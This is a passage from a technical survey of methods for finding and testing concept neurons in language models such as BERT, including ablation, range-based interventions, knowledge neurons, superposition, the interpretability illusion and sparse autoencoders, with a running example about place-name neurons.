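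These results may understate how much the neurons matter. The model could see the word it had to predict, which made the task much easier than predicting a masked word. The error rate also doesn't reflect changes that leave the top prediction the same, such as a fall in the correct word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6.

To shift a word from value z to value z′, for example from present to past, they used

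new z(n, w) = z(n, w) + α(n) (q_z′(n) − q_z(n))

where q_z(n) is neuron n's average on words with value z. The coefficient α(n) falls from β for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 and settled on 8.

Shifting neurons worked far better than zeroing them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons gave an error rate of 49 per cent and a CLWV of 37 per cent, so about three quarters of the errors were of the intended kind. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1 per cent and a CLWV of 0 per cent.

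As they shifted more neurons, CLWV rose and then levelled off. The table gives the value at which it levelled off and the number of neurons needed to reach it, averaged from their results for eight combinations of language and attribute in three layers.

| Ranking | CLWV, multilingual BERT | Neurons shifted | CLWV, XLM-R | Neurons shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.25 | 59 | 0.20 | 51 |
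| Linear | 0.21 | 93 | 0.20 | 79 |
| Gaussian | 0.16 | 91 | 0.09 | 90 |

In multilingual BERT, Probeless had the highest CLWV in 19 of the 24 cases and the linear ranking in the other five. In XLM-R, Probeless led in 11 and the linear ranking in eight, with five ties. The Gaussian ranking had supplied the best small sets of neurons for classifiers but never came first here in either model, so a ranking that is good for reading an attribute can be poor for changing it.

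In the English version of BERT-base, the linear ranking reached a slightly higher CLWV for tense than Probeless in layers 2 and 7 (0.49 and 0.55, against 0.47 and 0.50), but it needed 60 and 70 neurons where Probeless needed 20. Grammatical number was much harder to change, and no ranking exceeded a CLWV of 0.22 in any layer.

Probeless had a higher error rate and a higher CLWV in multilingual BERT. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless finds neurons the model uses for the attribute, but that the model also uses many of them for other things.

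However, the test favours Probeless. The size of each shift depends on the difference between two means, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. For an attribute with two values, the top 50 neurons in the Probeless ranking have the largest differences of any 50 in the layer, so the test shifts them the most. Giving every ranking a shift of the same total length would be fairer.

A β of 8 also pushes neurons far outside their normal range. In the example with Paris, a coefficient of 8 would move the neuron from 1.7 to −7.9, while its average on persons is 0.3. A changed prediction then shows that the model responds to extreme values, but it might not respond to ordinary ones. For places, it would make sense to start with a coefficient of 1 and report the results as the coefficient increases.

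A search for place neurons also needs a replacement for CLWV, because "Paris" can't be inflected into a person's name. One option is to measure the share of predictions that change from a place name to a person's name and count all other changes as side effects.

### Changing a neuron only within a range

The interventions described so far change a neuron regardless of its value. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) changed a neuron only when its value was typical of the concept they wanted to remove. They studied neurons in layer outputs, but their concepts were classes of whole texts, such as business news, rather than labelled tokens.

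They found that a neuron's activations on each class formed a roughly bell-shaped curve with its own centre. The curves overlapped less in the neurons most active on a class than in other neurons. For example, one neuron in the text-generating model Llama-3.2-3B had mid-range activations on news about microprocessors. Its activations were higher on technology stories about business and lower on stories that mixed in sport or world news.

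For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ on the target class, Haider and colleagues define the range as

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

and set the neuron to zero only inside it. If the curve is normal, this range covers 98.8 per cent of the class's own activations, but it can cover many of another class's too. Suppose two classes have the same σ. With their means 2σ apart, the range still includes 69 per cent of the other class's activations, and at 3σ apart it includes 31 per cent. The method can therefore spare other concepts only where a neuron separates them well.

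Haider and colleagues tested versions of BERT and GPT-2 trained to classify the texts, and Llama-3.2-3B with a few examples in its prompt. They ranked neurons in the penultimate layer by average absolute activation on the target class, then zeroed the top 50 per cent in BERT and GPT-2 and the top 30 per cent in Llama. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for news topics (AG-News), emotions, and types of encyclopedia article (DBPedia-14).

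| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neuron | Target class, range only | Other classes, whole neuron | Other classes, range only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| BERT, Emotions | −29.1 | −27.9 | +1.3 | +1.4 |
| BERT, DBPedia-14 | −2.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2, AG-News | −87.1 | −84.9 | −15.5 | −6.3 |
| GPT-2, Emotions | −73.5 | −73.7 | −10.3 | −4.4 |
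| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |

The range method reduced performance on the target class about as much as zeroing whole neurons, and in GPT-2 and Llama it harmed the other classes less. In BERT, the difference appeared only in the probabilities. On Emotions, the average probability of the correct answer for the other classes fell by 0.27 with whole neurons and by 0.07 with ranges. The one exception was AG-News in GPT-2, where this probability fell more with ranges (0.22) than with whole neurons (0.16). On two sets of film reviews, each with only two classes, the two methods gave similar results.

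Llama's other classes lost 48 to 66 points even with ranges, so the intervention is very unlikely to have removed only one concept. Ranking neurons by average activation probably contributes to this, because a neuron with large values on every text ranks high for every class.

Haider and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts words less well, on Wikipedia text. Llama's perplexity was 7.0 before any change, 11.6 to 12.8 with whole neurons set to zero, and 7.9 to 8.1 with only the ranges set to zero. Replacing whole neurons with a mean raised perplexity by 7.4 to 8.8, more than zeroing them did, so using the mean isn't always less damaging. Mean replacement within ranges raised it by less than 0.7.

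Part of the advantage of ranges may be that they change fewer activations. A useful control would be to zero the same share of activations in randomly chosen ranges.

For places, one could calculate the neuron's activation range on labelled place tokens and change the neuron only on tokens where its activation falls within that range. This would help if the neuron is high on places and low on past-tense verbs, but not if it is equally high on all names, because places and persons would then have the same range.

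### Starting from the model's output

Other methods start from the output and look for neurons that affect it. The neurons they find, like the noun neurons in Llama-3-8B, may not respond to the category in the input.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for feed-forward neurons that help BERT-base complete facts such as "The capital of Ireland is Dublin". They hid the answer and scored each neuron at the gap by

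Attr(n) = v ∫₀¹ P′(αv) dα

where v is the neuron's ordinary value, P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value x, and P′ is the slope of P. They approximated the integral in 20 steps.

As defined, the integral equals P(v) − P(0), the drop in the answer's probability when that one neuron is set to zero. If the answer has a probability of 0.60 normally and 0.50 with the neuron at zero, the score is 0.10.

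For each fact, they used several differently worded prompts, selected the high-scoring neurons for each prompt, and kept only those that most of the prompts shared. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They applied the method to 27,738 facts covering 34 relations, including capitals and places of birth.

Setting a fact's neurons to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29 per cent on average, which would take a probability of 0.60 to 0.43. Doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Zeroing neurons chosen for their high activations reduced it by only 1.5 per cent. A high activation is therefore a poor sign that a feed-forward neuron affects the model's answer, though this comparison didn't include rankings that contrast one category with another.

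The score already measures the effect of zeroing, so the 29 per cent is less independent evidence than the tests on new text. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mentioned both a fact's subject and its answer, and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.49 on these texts, compared with 0.02 on texts that mentioned only the subject.

The two neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland", but only 1.27 on a sentence that called Dublin "the most iconic destination" in Ireland. They seem to respond to the statement about a capital rather than to Dublin as a place, so a search for place neurons could easily miss them.

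Dai and colleagues also tried to erase whole relations. For place of birth, they took the 20 neurons most often identified for its facts and deleted what those neurons add to the layer's output. Perplexity roughly doubled on place-of-birth prompts, from 1,450 to 2,996, but rose by only 1 per cent on other relations. The effect is selective, but there was little knowledge to erase, since a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT had typically given the right birthplace a probability of about 1 in 1,450 before the deletion.

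In another test, they tried to change the model's answer, for example from one city to another. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from what each neuron adds to the output, and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer came first in 34 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But this edit matters only when the neuron is active, and most random neurons are probably nearly inactive at the gap. Success may therefore show only that a neuron is active in the right context, not that it stored the fact.

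*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) examines the claim that such neurons store knowledge, which it calls ambitious. It traces the idea to Geva and colleagues (2021), who found that single feed-forward neurons respond to shallow patterns in text. If zeroing a neuron lowers the probability of the correct answer, that does not prove the neuron stored the fact, because zeroing a neuron that merely makes "Dublin" more likely after "capital" and "Ireland" would also lower it.

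Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, looked for neurons in GPT-2 large that affect the probabilities of a chosen list of words. They averaged the last-layer vectors from 2,000 hateful sentences and fed the result into the model as if it were a word. They then zeroed each feed-forward neuron in turn and added up the absolute changes in the chosen words' log-probabilities. The calculation passes each layer's result straight to the prediction step, so it misses effects that work through later layers. A test for place neurons could use sentences about cities and a list of city names.

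Zeroing the top ten neurons reduced the average probability of the correct last word in ten hateful sentences to 0.000005. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's about 50,000 tokens would give 0.00002. Since the model did worse than guessing, it probably lost much more than a concept of hate, and only a test on neutral sentences could rule that out.

The results on gender are more selective. Kavuri and colleagues used short biographies and counted a prediction as male if masculine words had a higher total probability than feminine ones. Zeroing one neuron associated with women reduced accuracy on biographies of women from 95 to 14 per cent, while accuracy on biographies of men stayed at 98 per cent. But the measure compares only the two groups of words, so making "she" slightly less likely in every context could give the same result without affecting anything else the model represents about women.

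They also zeroed one male and one female neuron together and measured how often the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in a pair. The rate fell from 61 to 51 per cent, close to the ideal of 50. A badly damaged model that chose at random would also score about 50, so this measure needs a separate check that the model still works.

### When nothing changes, or everything does

If zeroing a neuron has no effect, another neuron may be providing the same information. Suppose a later layer treats a word as a place whenever neurons P and Q add up to more than 1, and both have the value 1.5 on "Paris". Zeroing either neuron leaves a sum of 1.5, so nothing changes. Only zeroing both reveals that the model uses them. Such redundancy could explain why Antverg and Belinkov could zero hundreds of neurons without causing errors, though the model may also not have used many of them.

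Nearby words can act as a backup too. Even if the vector for "Paris" no longer encodes that it is a place, "city" and "mayor" may remain in the sentence, and attention in the next layer can restore the information from them. A researcher who finds no effect should therefore change progressively larger groups of neurons, including likely near copies, and repeat the test at several word positions and layers. If there is still no effect, the claim that the model uses these neurons becomes much less plausible.

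Zeroing a neuron can worsen predictions for places even if the neuron had nothing to do with them, because it can disrupt the model in general. BERT rescales all 768 numbers together in each layer, so changing one very large value can alter the rest. Suppose one neuron has the value 10 and the others average zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zeroing that neuron reduces the standard deviation of the whole vector from about 0.62 to 0.50. If the next rescaling divides by the standard deviation, all the other neurons come out about 23 per cent larger.

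The test therefore needs gaps that hide places, persons and ordinary words. It also needs random neurons whose usual values are about as large as the place neurons' values. The numbers in the following invented example are average changes in the log-probability of the correct word.

| Neurons set to their mean | Places | Persons | Ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for places | −0.90 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
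| Ten random neurons of similar size | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Ablating the place neurons lowers the score on places by 0.70 more than the score on persons, and ablating the random neurons produces no such difference. That would be good evidence that BERT uses the place neurons to predict places. If the first row were −0.90 in all three columns, the score on places would fall just as much, but that would be a sign of general damage to the model.

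## Why one neuron rarely stands for one concept

If ten neurons pass this test, BERT uses them to predict places, but none of them necessarily stands for places alone. A neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, and the concept it seems to represent can change with the text. Other neurons may carry the same information, and the neuron may actually respond to a pattern that nobody labelled. Many researchers have therefore stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit of analysis, though the alternatives have faults too.

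### Three concepts in two neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) attributes such neurons to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has a direction, a fixed combination of values across the neurons, and these directions overlap.

A layer with two neurons might have to represent three concepts: places, persons and dates. If we draw the neurons as the two axes of a graph, each concept is an arrow, and the arrows are spaced as far apart as possible, at 120 degrees. The table gives each neuron's value on a token with one of the concepts. The last two columns give the values after all three arrows are rotated by 30 degrees.

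| Token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 after the turn | Neuron 2 after the turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Person | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |
| Date | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | −1 |

To tell whether a token is a place, a later layer can multiply each of the token's two neuron values by the corresponding value for places and add the results. This gives 1 for a place and −0.5 for a person or a date. A step that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the −0.5. The same method works for persons and dates, so two neurons are enough for all three concepts. Neuron 1 looks like a place neuron, but its value also drops for persons and dates. Neuron 2 is positive for persons and equally negative for dates.

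The scheme becomes inaccurate when a token has two concepts. A token that counted as both a place and a person would have the sum of the two arrows, (0.5, 0.87), and both concepts would appear at half strength. This rarely happens if the concepts are rare. If each applied to 2 per cent of tokens, independently of the others, about one token in 850 would have two or more.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important in separate dimensions and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

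In a real layer with 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 in the example. BERT could therefore represent thousands of concepts with only slight interference between any two.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis, and cites work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even when the network had more than enough neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) attributes this to the random values a network starts with, which can put two concepts on the same neuron by chance. A BERT neuron that responds to both places and past-tense verbs therefore doesn't prove that BERT has too few neurons to give each concept its own.

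Some concepts may also have their own neuron. The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* describes small models in which the concepts that most reduced the training loss got their own dimensions, while less important ones shared dimensions. Places and persons are common in BERT's training text, so they might get their own too, but this is speculation. The survey also reports that Gurnee and colleagues found many concepts in superposition in early layers and some dedicated neurons in middle layers. Those were feed-forward neurons, so the finding may not apply to other kinds of neurons.

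### Why layer outputs have no natural axes

The 30-degree rotation in the table leaves the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them unchanged. If we rotate the later layer's weights by the same amount, its output stays exactly the same. But neuron 1 now contrasts places with persons, and neuron 2 is equally high for both kinds of name, so a neuron ranking would change even though the model's predictions didn't.

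Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture makes individual axes special. BERT's feed-forward blocks have one because the activation function applies a nonlinear transformation to each of the 3,072 hidden values separately. Rotating the hidden vectors before this step would change the result, which creates an incentive during training to align concepts with single hidden units, where the function can suppress interference from other concepts.

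A layer's output doesn't pass through an activation function that acts on each dimension separately. The next steps multiply the output by matrices, which can compensate for almost any rotation. Elhage and colleagues normally reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis, so they wouldn't apply it to BERT's 768 output dimensions.

The argument doesn't fully hold for BERT, because layer normalisation multiplies each output dimension by its own learned number, and some dimensions are clear outliers. However, this multiplication changes a dimension's scale without filtering out interference, so it gives little reason to expect places to line up with one dimension.

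A privileged basis doesn't guarantee that each neuron stands for one concept, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites recent work in which the wide hidden layers of feed-forward blocks were easier to interpret. Someone looking for a single neuron for places probably has a better chance among the 3,072 hidden units than among the 768 outputs.

### When the meaning changes with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, show how easily a neuron can appear to have a clear meaning. They ran 624,712 sentences through BERT-base and recorded the last layer's vector for the special token at the start of each sentence. The sentences came from four collections:

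- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 other passages from Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

On the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. On the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The top sentences from any one dataset suggested a clear concept for the neuron, but the three concepts had nothing in common.

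To see how common this was, two annotators looked at each of 87 sets of ten sentences and noted any shared pattern. They knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top sentences or a random selection. Some sets contained the top sentences for a random direction, which mixes all 768 neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Average number of sentences in a pattern |
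|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random selection | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the collections. This figure is rough because each collection supplied only five to eight of the 25 neuron sets.

In the experiment, the top sentences for random directions showed patterns at almost the same rate as those for BERT's output dimensions. If the output dimensions were special, their rate should be higher. We would expect near-equal rates if the last layer has no privileged basis.

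Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The first is that the collections occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, which a linear classifier could separate with high accuracy, so the top sentences for a neuron come from a different region in each collection. The second is that neighbouring vectors tend to belong to similar sentences. The few sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction is meaningless. The third is that people see patterns that aren't there. The number of patterns found per set ranged from 0.56 to 1.6 across annotators.

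They also distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. Moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept, whatever the starting point.
- A **dataset-level concept** has a direction that works only in the region occupied by one collection.
- A **local concept** forms a cluster, but no direction leads steadily towards more of it.

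A global neuron for places would activate more strongly on place names in news, novels and reviews. A dataset-level neuron might do so only in news. If "place" were purely a local concept, no neuron's activation would track it, although a clustering method could still find it.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. A token whose frequency is unrelated to the neuron has a 2/5!, or 1.7 per cent, chance of rising or falling steadily through all five groups. In single collections, 23 to 30 per cent of the neuron–token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.6 per cent, or about 11,000 pairs, showed it in the same direction in all four collections, but chance would produce almost none, so BERT does have some global directions. The tokens with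 the most such neurons were mainly grammatical words such as "can" and "is", and the twenty that the paper lists include no place names.

A search with labelled tokens is less exposed to the illusion because it starts from a chosen concept and averages over hundreds of tokens instead of reading ten extreme ones. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied vectors for whole sentences and left vectors for individual words to later work. They looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too.

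A ranking based only on news could still pick out dataset-level neurons. A test can catch them by sorting the tokens in each collection by the neuron's activation, splitting them into five groups, and checking whether the share of places rises or falls steadily from group to group. In a single collection, about 13 of 768 unrelated neurons would pass by chance. If the share must change in the same direction in three collections, the expected number is below 0.001.

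### Many equally good lists

A neuron that tracks places in every kind of text may still have many equivalents. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, measured how much BERT's neurons duplicate each other. They recorded all 9,984 neurons on about 44,000 tokens of the Penn Treebank and correlated every pair. They then defined the distance between neurons x and y as

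distance(x, y) = 1 − |correlation(x, y)|

so that two neurons with opposite signs also count as similar. After clustering the neurons by this distance, they kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained classifiers on what was left. The eleven tasks included semantic tagging, which covers places and persons.

Discarding 85 per cent of BERT's neurons, or 92 per cent of XLNet's, did not reduce average accuracy. About 1,500 neurons remained in BERT.

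"Redundant" is used loosely here. The clustering cut-off was a distance of 0.7, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3, and two neurons with that correlation share only 9 per cent of their variance. So many of the neurons removed were probably not near copies of the ones kept, but the classifiers worked without whatever information was unique to the removed neurons. An average over eleven tasks could also hide worse performance on one uncommon tag.

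With a stricter cut-off of 0.3, about 95 per cent of the clusters contained neurons from only one layer or from adjacent layers, so close duplicates are mostly near each other. Whole layers also overlap in what they can do. On some word-tagging tasks, as many as 11 of BERT's layers, each used alone, came within 1 per cent of a classifier trained on all the layers together.

A list of the top ten place neurons is therefore one of many good lists. If each of the ten had two near copies, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lists that worked almost equally well. Two studies could publish correct lists that have no neurons in common.

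Reporting groups of neurons solves much of the problem. A researcher can cluster the neurons by correlation, rank the clusters, and list every member of the best ones. Calculating the correlations on names as well as on ordinary text helps, because two neurons that both respond to capital letters will be correlated in ordinary text even if only one of them also distinguishes places from persons. The clusters also suggest which neurons to change together when testing the model.

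### Patterns that nobody labelled

A neuron might activate strongly on "Paris", "airport", "abroad" and "home", which are all places one can travel to. In a search for place names, "Paris" would raise the neuron's score and the other three words would lower it. A researcher with labels for names, common nouns and adverbs might call the neuron polysemantic, but with the label "destination", it would appear to represent a single concept.

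Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) formalize this point in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to, and a neuron as the set of examples that activate it. These sets can differ. For example, the month neuron in the translation model also responded to "presidential".

On this view, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on which sets people have names for. Zhang and colleagues cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that many neurons that look polysemantic detect a single coherent pattern.

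They also prove when an exact match is possible for units that read one direction and become active above a cut-off. One unit can separate places exactly only if the smallest convex region (one without dents or holes) around the place vectors doesn't meet the smallest convex region around all the other vectors. A group of units that must all be active needs only that no other token lie inside the region around the places. If some river names lie between city names in the vector space, even such a group can't isolate the cities.

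The condition is stricter for a single output dimension of BERT, because its direction is fixed. Its values would have to be higher for all place tokens than for all other tokens, or lower for all of them. Even one person mislabelled as a place could prevent this. An exact match is therefore unrealistic, and a high score means only that the neuron's pattern and the label overlap a lot.

A labelled search can correctly find that a neuron separates places from persons even if the neuron responds to destinations. Showing that it responds to places and nothing broader requires a second search that starts from the neuron's activations. One can collect the tokens outside the concept that activate it most, look for what they share, label that pattern and score the neuron again. In the example, "airport" and "abroad" would quickly suggest "destination".

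### Directions instead of neurons

If concepts don't have to line up with single neurons, we can look for their directions instead. We can take a direction from the weights of a linear probe, or subtract the average vector for persons from the average vector for places. In the two-neuron example, the direction for places is (1, 0) before the turn and (0.87, 0.5) after it, and it works equally well in both cases.

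When the concept is already known, *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends considering supervised methods such as probes, which may be more reliable than methods that discover concepts without labels. The survey also lists cases where a single direction is not enough because the concept occupies several dimensions or a curved surface.

Using a direction instead of a single neuron solves only the problem that a concept may not align with one neuron's axis. Finding the direction with a probe still requires labels, so the probe can miss the same unlabelled patterns. A direction's apparent meaning can also depend on the corpus, since the interpretability illusion affected random directions as much as neurons. Because a direction usually involves all 768 neurons, it doesn't by itself provide a short list of neurons to examine.

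### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without labels. It is a small network that researchers train on the saved activations of another model. For an activation vector h, such as the 768 numbers for one token, it computes

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in)

ĥ = W_out z + b_out

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of z are called features, and there are more of them than neurons, for example 8 × 768 = 6,144. Each column of W_out is one feature's direction, so ĥ adds up the directions of the active features.

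Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term makes ĥ resemble h, and the second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with only a few features. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise, the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking every zᵢ and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making fewer features active.

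Suppose we give an autoencoder one feature for each arrow in the two-neuron example, use the same directions in both matrices, and set the constants b to zero. For a place, h is (1, 0), and the values before ReLU are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After ReLU, only the place feature is active, and ĥ is exactly (1, 0). For a token that is both a place and a person, the place and person features are each active at 0.5 instead of 1, so ĥ has half the correct length.

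The features have no names at first, so researchers read the texts on which a feature is active and describe what those texts have in common. With labelled tokens, they can also record each feature's activation on every token and rank the features for places with the same scores used for neurons.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that many features respond to one concept more cleanly than neurons do, and that changing some of these features changes the model's output in the expected way. Most evidence comparing sparse autoencoder designs comes from Llama and Gemma, two families of text-generating models, so it may not apply to BERT.

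### Faults in the learned features

The features that an autoencoder finds depend partly on how it was built. According to the survey, two autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values often share fewer than half of their features. In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50 per cent of the features may be dead, meaning that they almost never activate, and others may duplicate each other.

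Two further faults would directly affect a search for places. In feature splitting, one feature of a small autoencoder becomes several in a larger one, so "place" might split into separate features for cities and rivers. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some tokens because a more specific feature covers them. If "London" has its own feature whose direction already includes part of the direction for places, the autoencoder can reduce its penalty on active features by leaving the place feature at zero. The place feature would then miss London but still work on less familiar towns. The survey's example is a feature for words that start with "s", which fails on "short" because "short" has its own feature.

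In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) question whether the usual tests can show that features are meaningful. They created artificial data from features they had chosen. Three of four leading sparse autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of these features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance. A sparse autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations well without finding the right features.

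On real activations, they also compared trained autoencoders with versions that constrained either the feature directions or the activation patterns to random values.

| Test | Trained autoencoders | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These results show that good scores on these tests are weak evidence that the features are real, though they don't prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing. A search for place neurons needs a similar control. If the best of 768 random directions separates places as well as the best neuron, the neuron isn't special.

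Naming the features is difficult too. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), in every setting, more than nine in ten sampled features had no name, which made it impossible to compare names between autoencoders with different starting values. The names depended on how much of a feature its best-fitting category covered, so more features might have had names with a larger set of categories.

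### Several descriptions for one neuron

Another response to polysemantic neurons is to keep the neuron as the unit and give it more than one description. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, do this with several language-model agents:

1. The system collects the passages that activate a neuron most, from chat logs and web text.
2. One agent writes a broad first explanation that includes every plausible pattern.
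3. A second agent breaks this into single conditions, and a clustering step groups the conditions that mean similar things. Each group becomes one candidate meaning.
4. A third agent rewrites the description of each meaning over about five rounds. After each round, the system scores how well activations predicted from the description correlate with the real ones on new text.

Liu and colleagues found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the layer, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average scores by 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66.

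The main comparison is with the same system without rewriting, so the gain measures only the benefit of rewriting. The number of meanings also depends on how finely the agents divide an explanation and how the clustering groups the pieces, so a count of five doesn't show that a neuron has five separate functions in the model.

Liu and colleagues didn't test BERT, and part of their method would need to change for it. They start from a neuron's highest activations, but low values also matter in BERT, so a researcher could run the system on both ends of the range or on the activation ranges that Haider and colleagues used. For a neuron at the top of the place ranking, the most useful result would be a second meaning that the labels don't cover, such as months or past-tense verbs.

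### The case for reading neurons directly

When researchers use a probe or an autoencoder, part of what they see comes from the extra model they trained. Wilam gives this as a reason to use direct readings such as the calibrated concept profile. A difference in average activations requires no extra trained model, and it identifies units of the original model that a researcher can remove or change. Wilam accepts that the field had good reasons to move away from direct readings, including neurons with mixed meanings and results that didn't transfer between studies. Wilam doesn't take a side on whether neurons or learned features are the better unit.

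Reading neurons directly is particularly useful for comparing checkpoints, which are versions of one model saved at different points in training. Each neuron keeps its position, and Wilam used this to follow the neurons for Python constructs over two trillion tokens of training. Similarly, a researcher could train BERT further to label names, then compare neuron 300 before and after on the same sentences. An autoencoder trained on the earlier version might not fit the later one, and a new autoencoder would have different features partly because of its random starting values. Researchers can train a crosscoder, a variant that learns one set of features for both versions, but this again puts a trained model between them and the neurons.

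This advantage is limited because neuron 300 keeps its number during further training, but its function may change. Also, Wilam studied feed-forward neurons, which have a privileged basis. BERT's output dimensions are just as easy to track, but there is less reason to expect each to mean something.

We can partly measure whether a concept is better described by a few neurons or by a direction. Elhage and colleagues call a representation aligned with its basis if each concept's direction uses one axis, and partly aligned if it uses only a few. To measure this for places, we can standardise the activations, subtract the average vector for persons from the average vector for places, and scale the result to length 1, so that the squares of its 768 entries add up to 1. In a random direction, the ten largest squares make up about 10 per cent of this sum. If they make up 80 per cent for places,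 a list of ten neurons captures most of the difference between the two averages, whereas at 12 per cent the direction is the better description.
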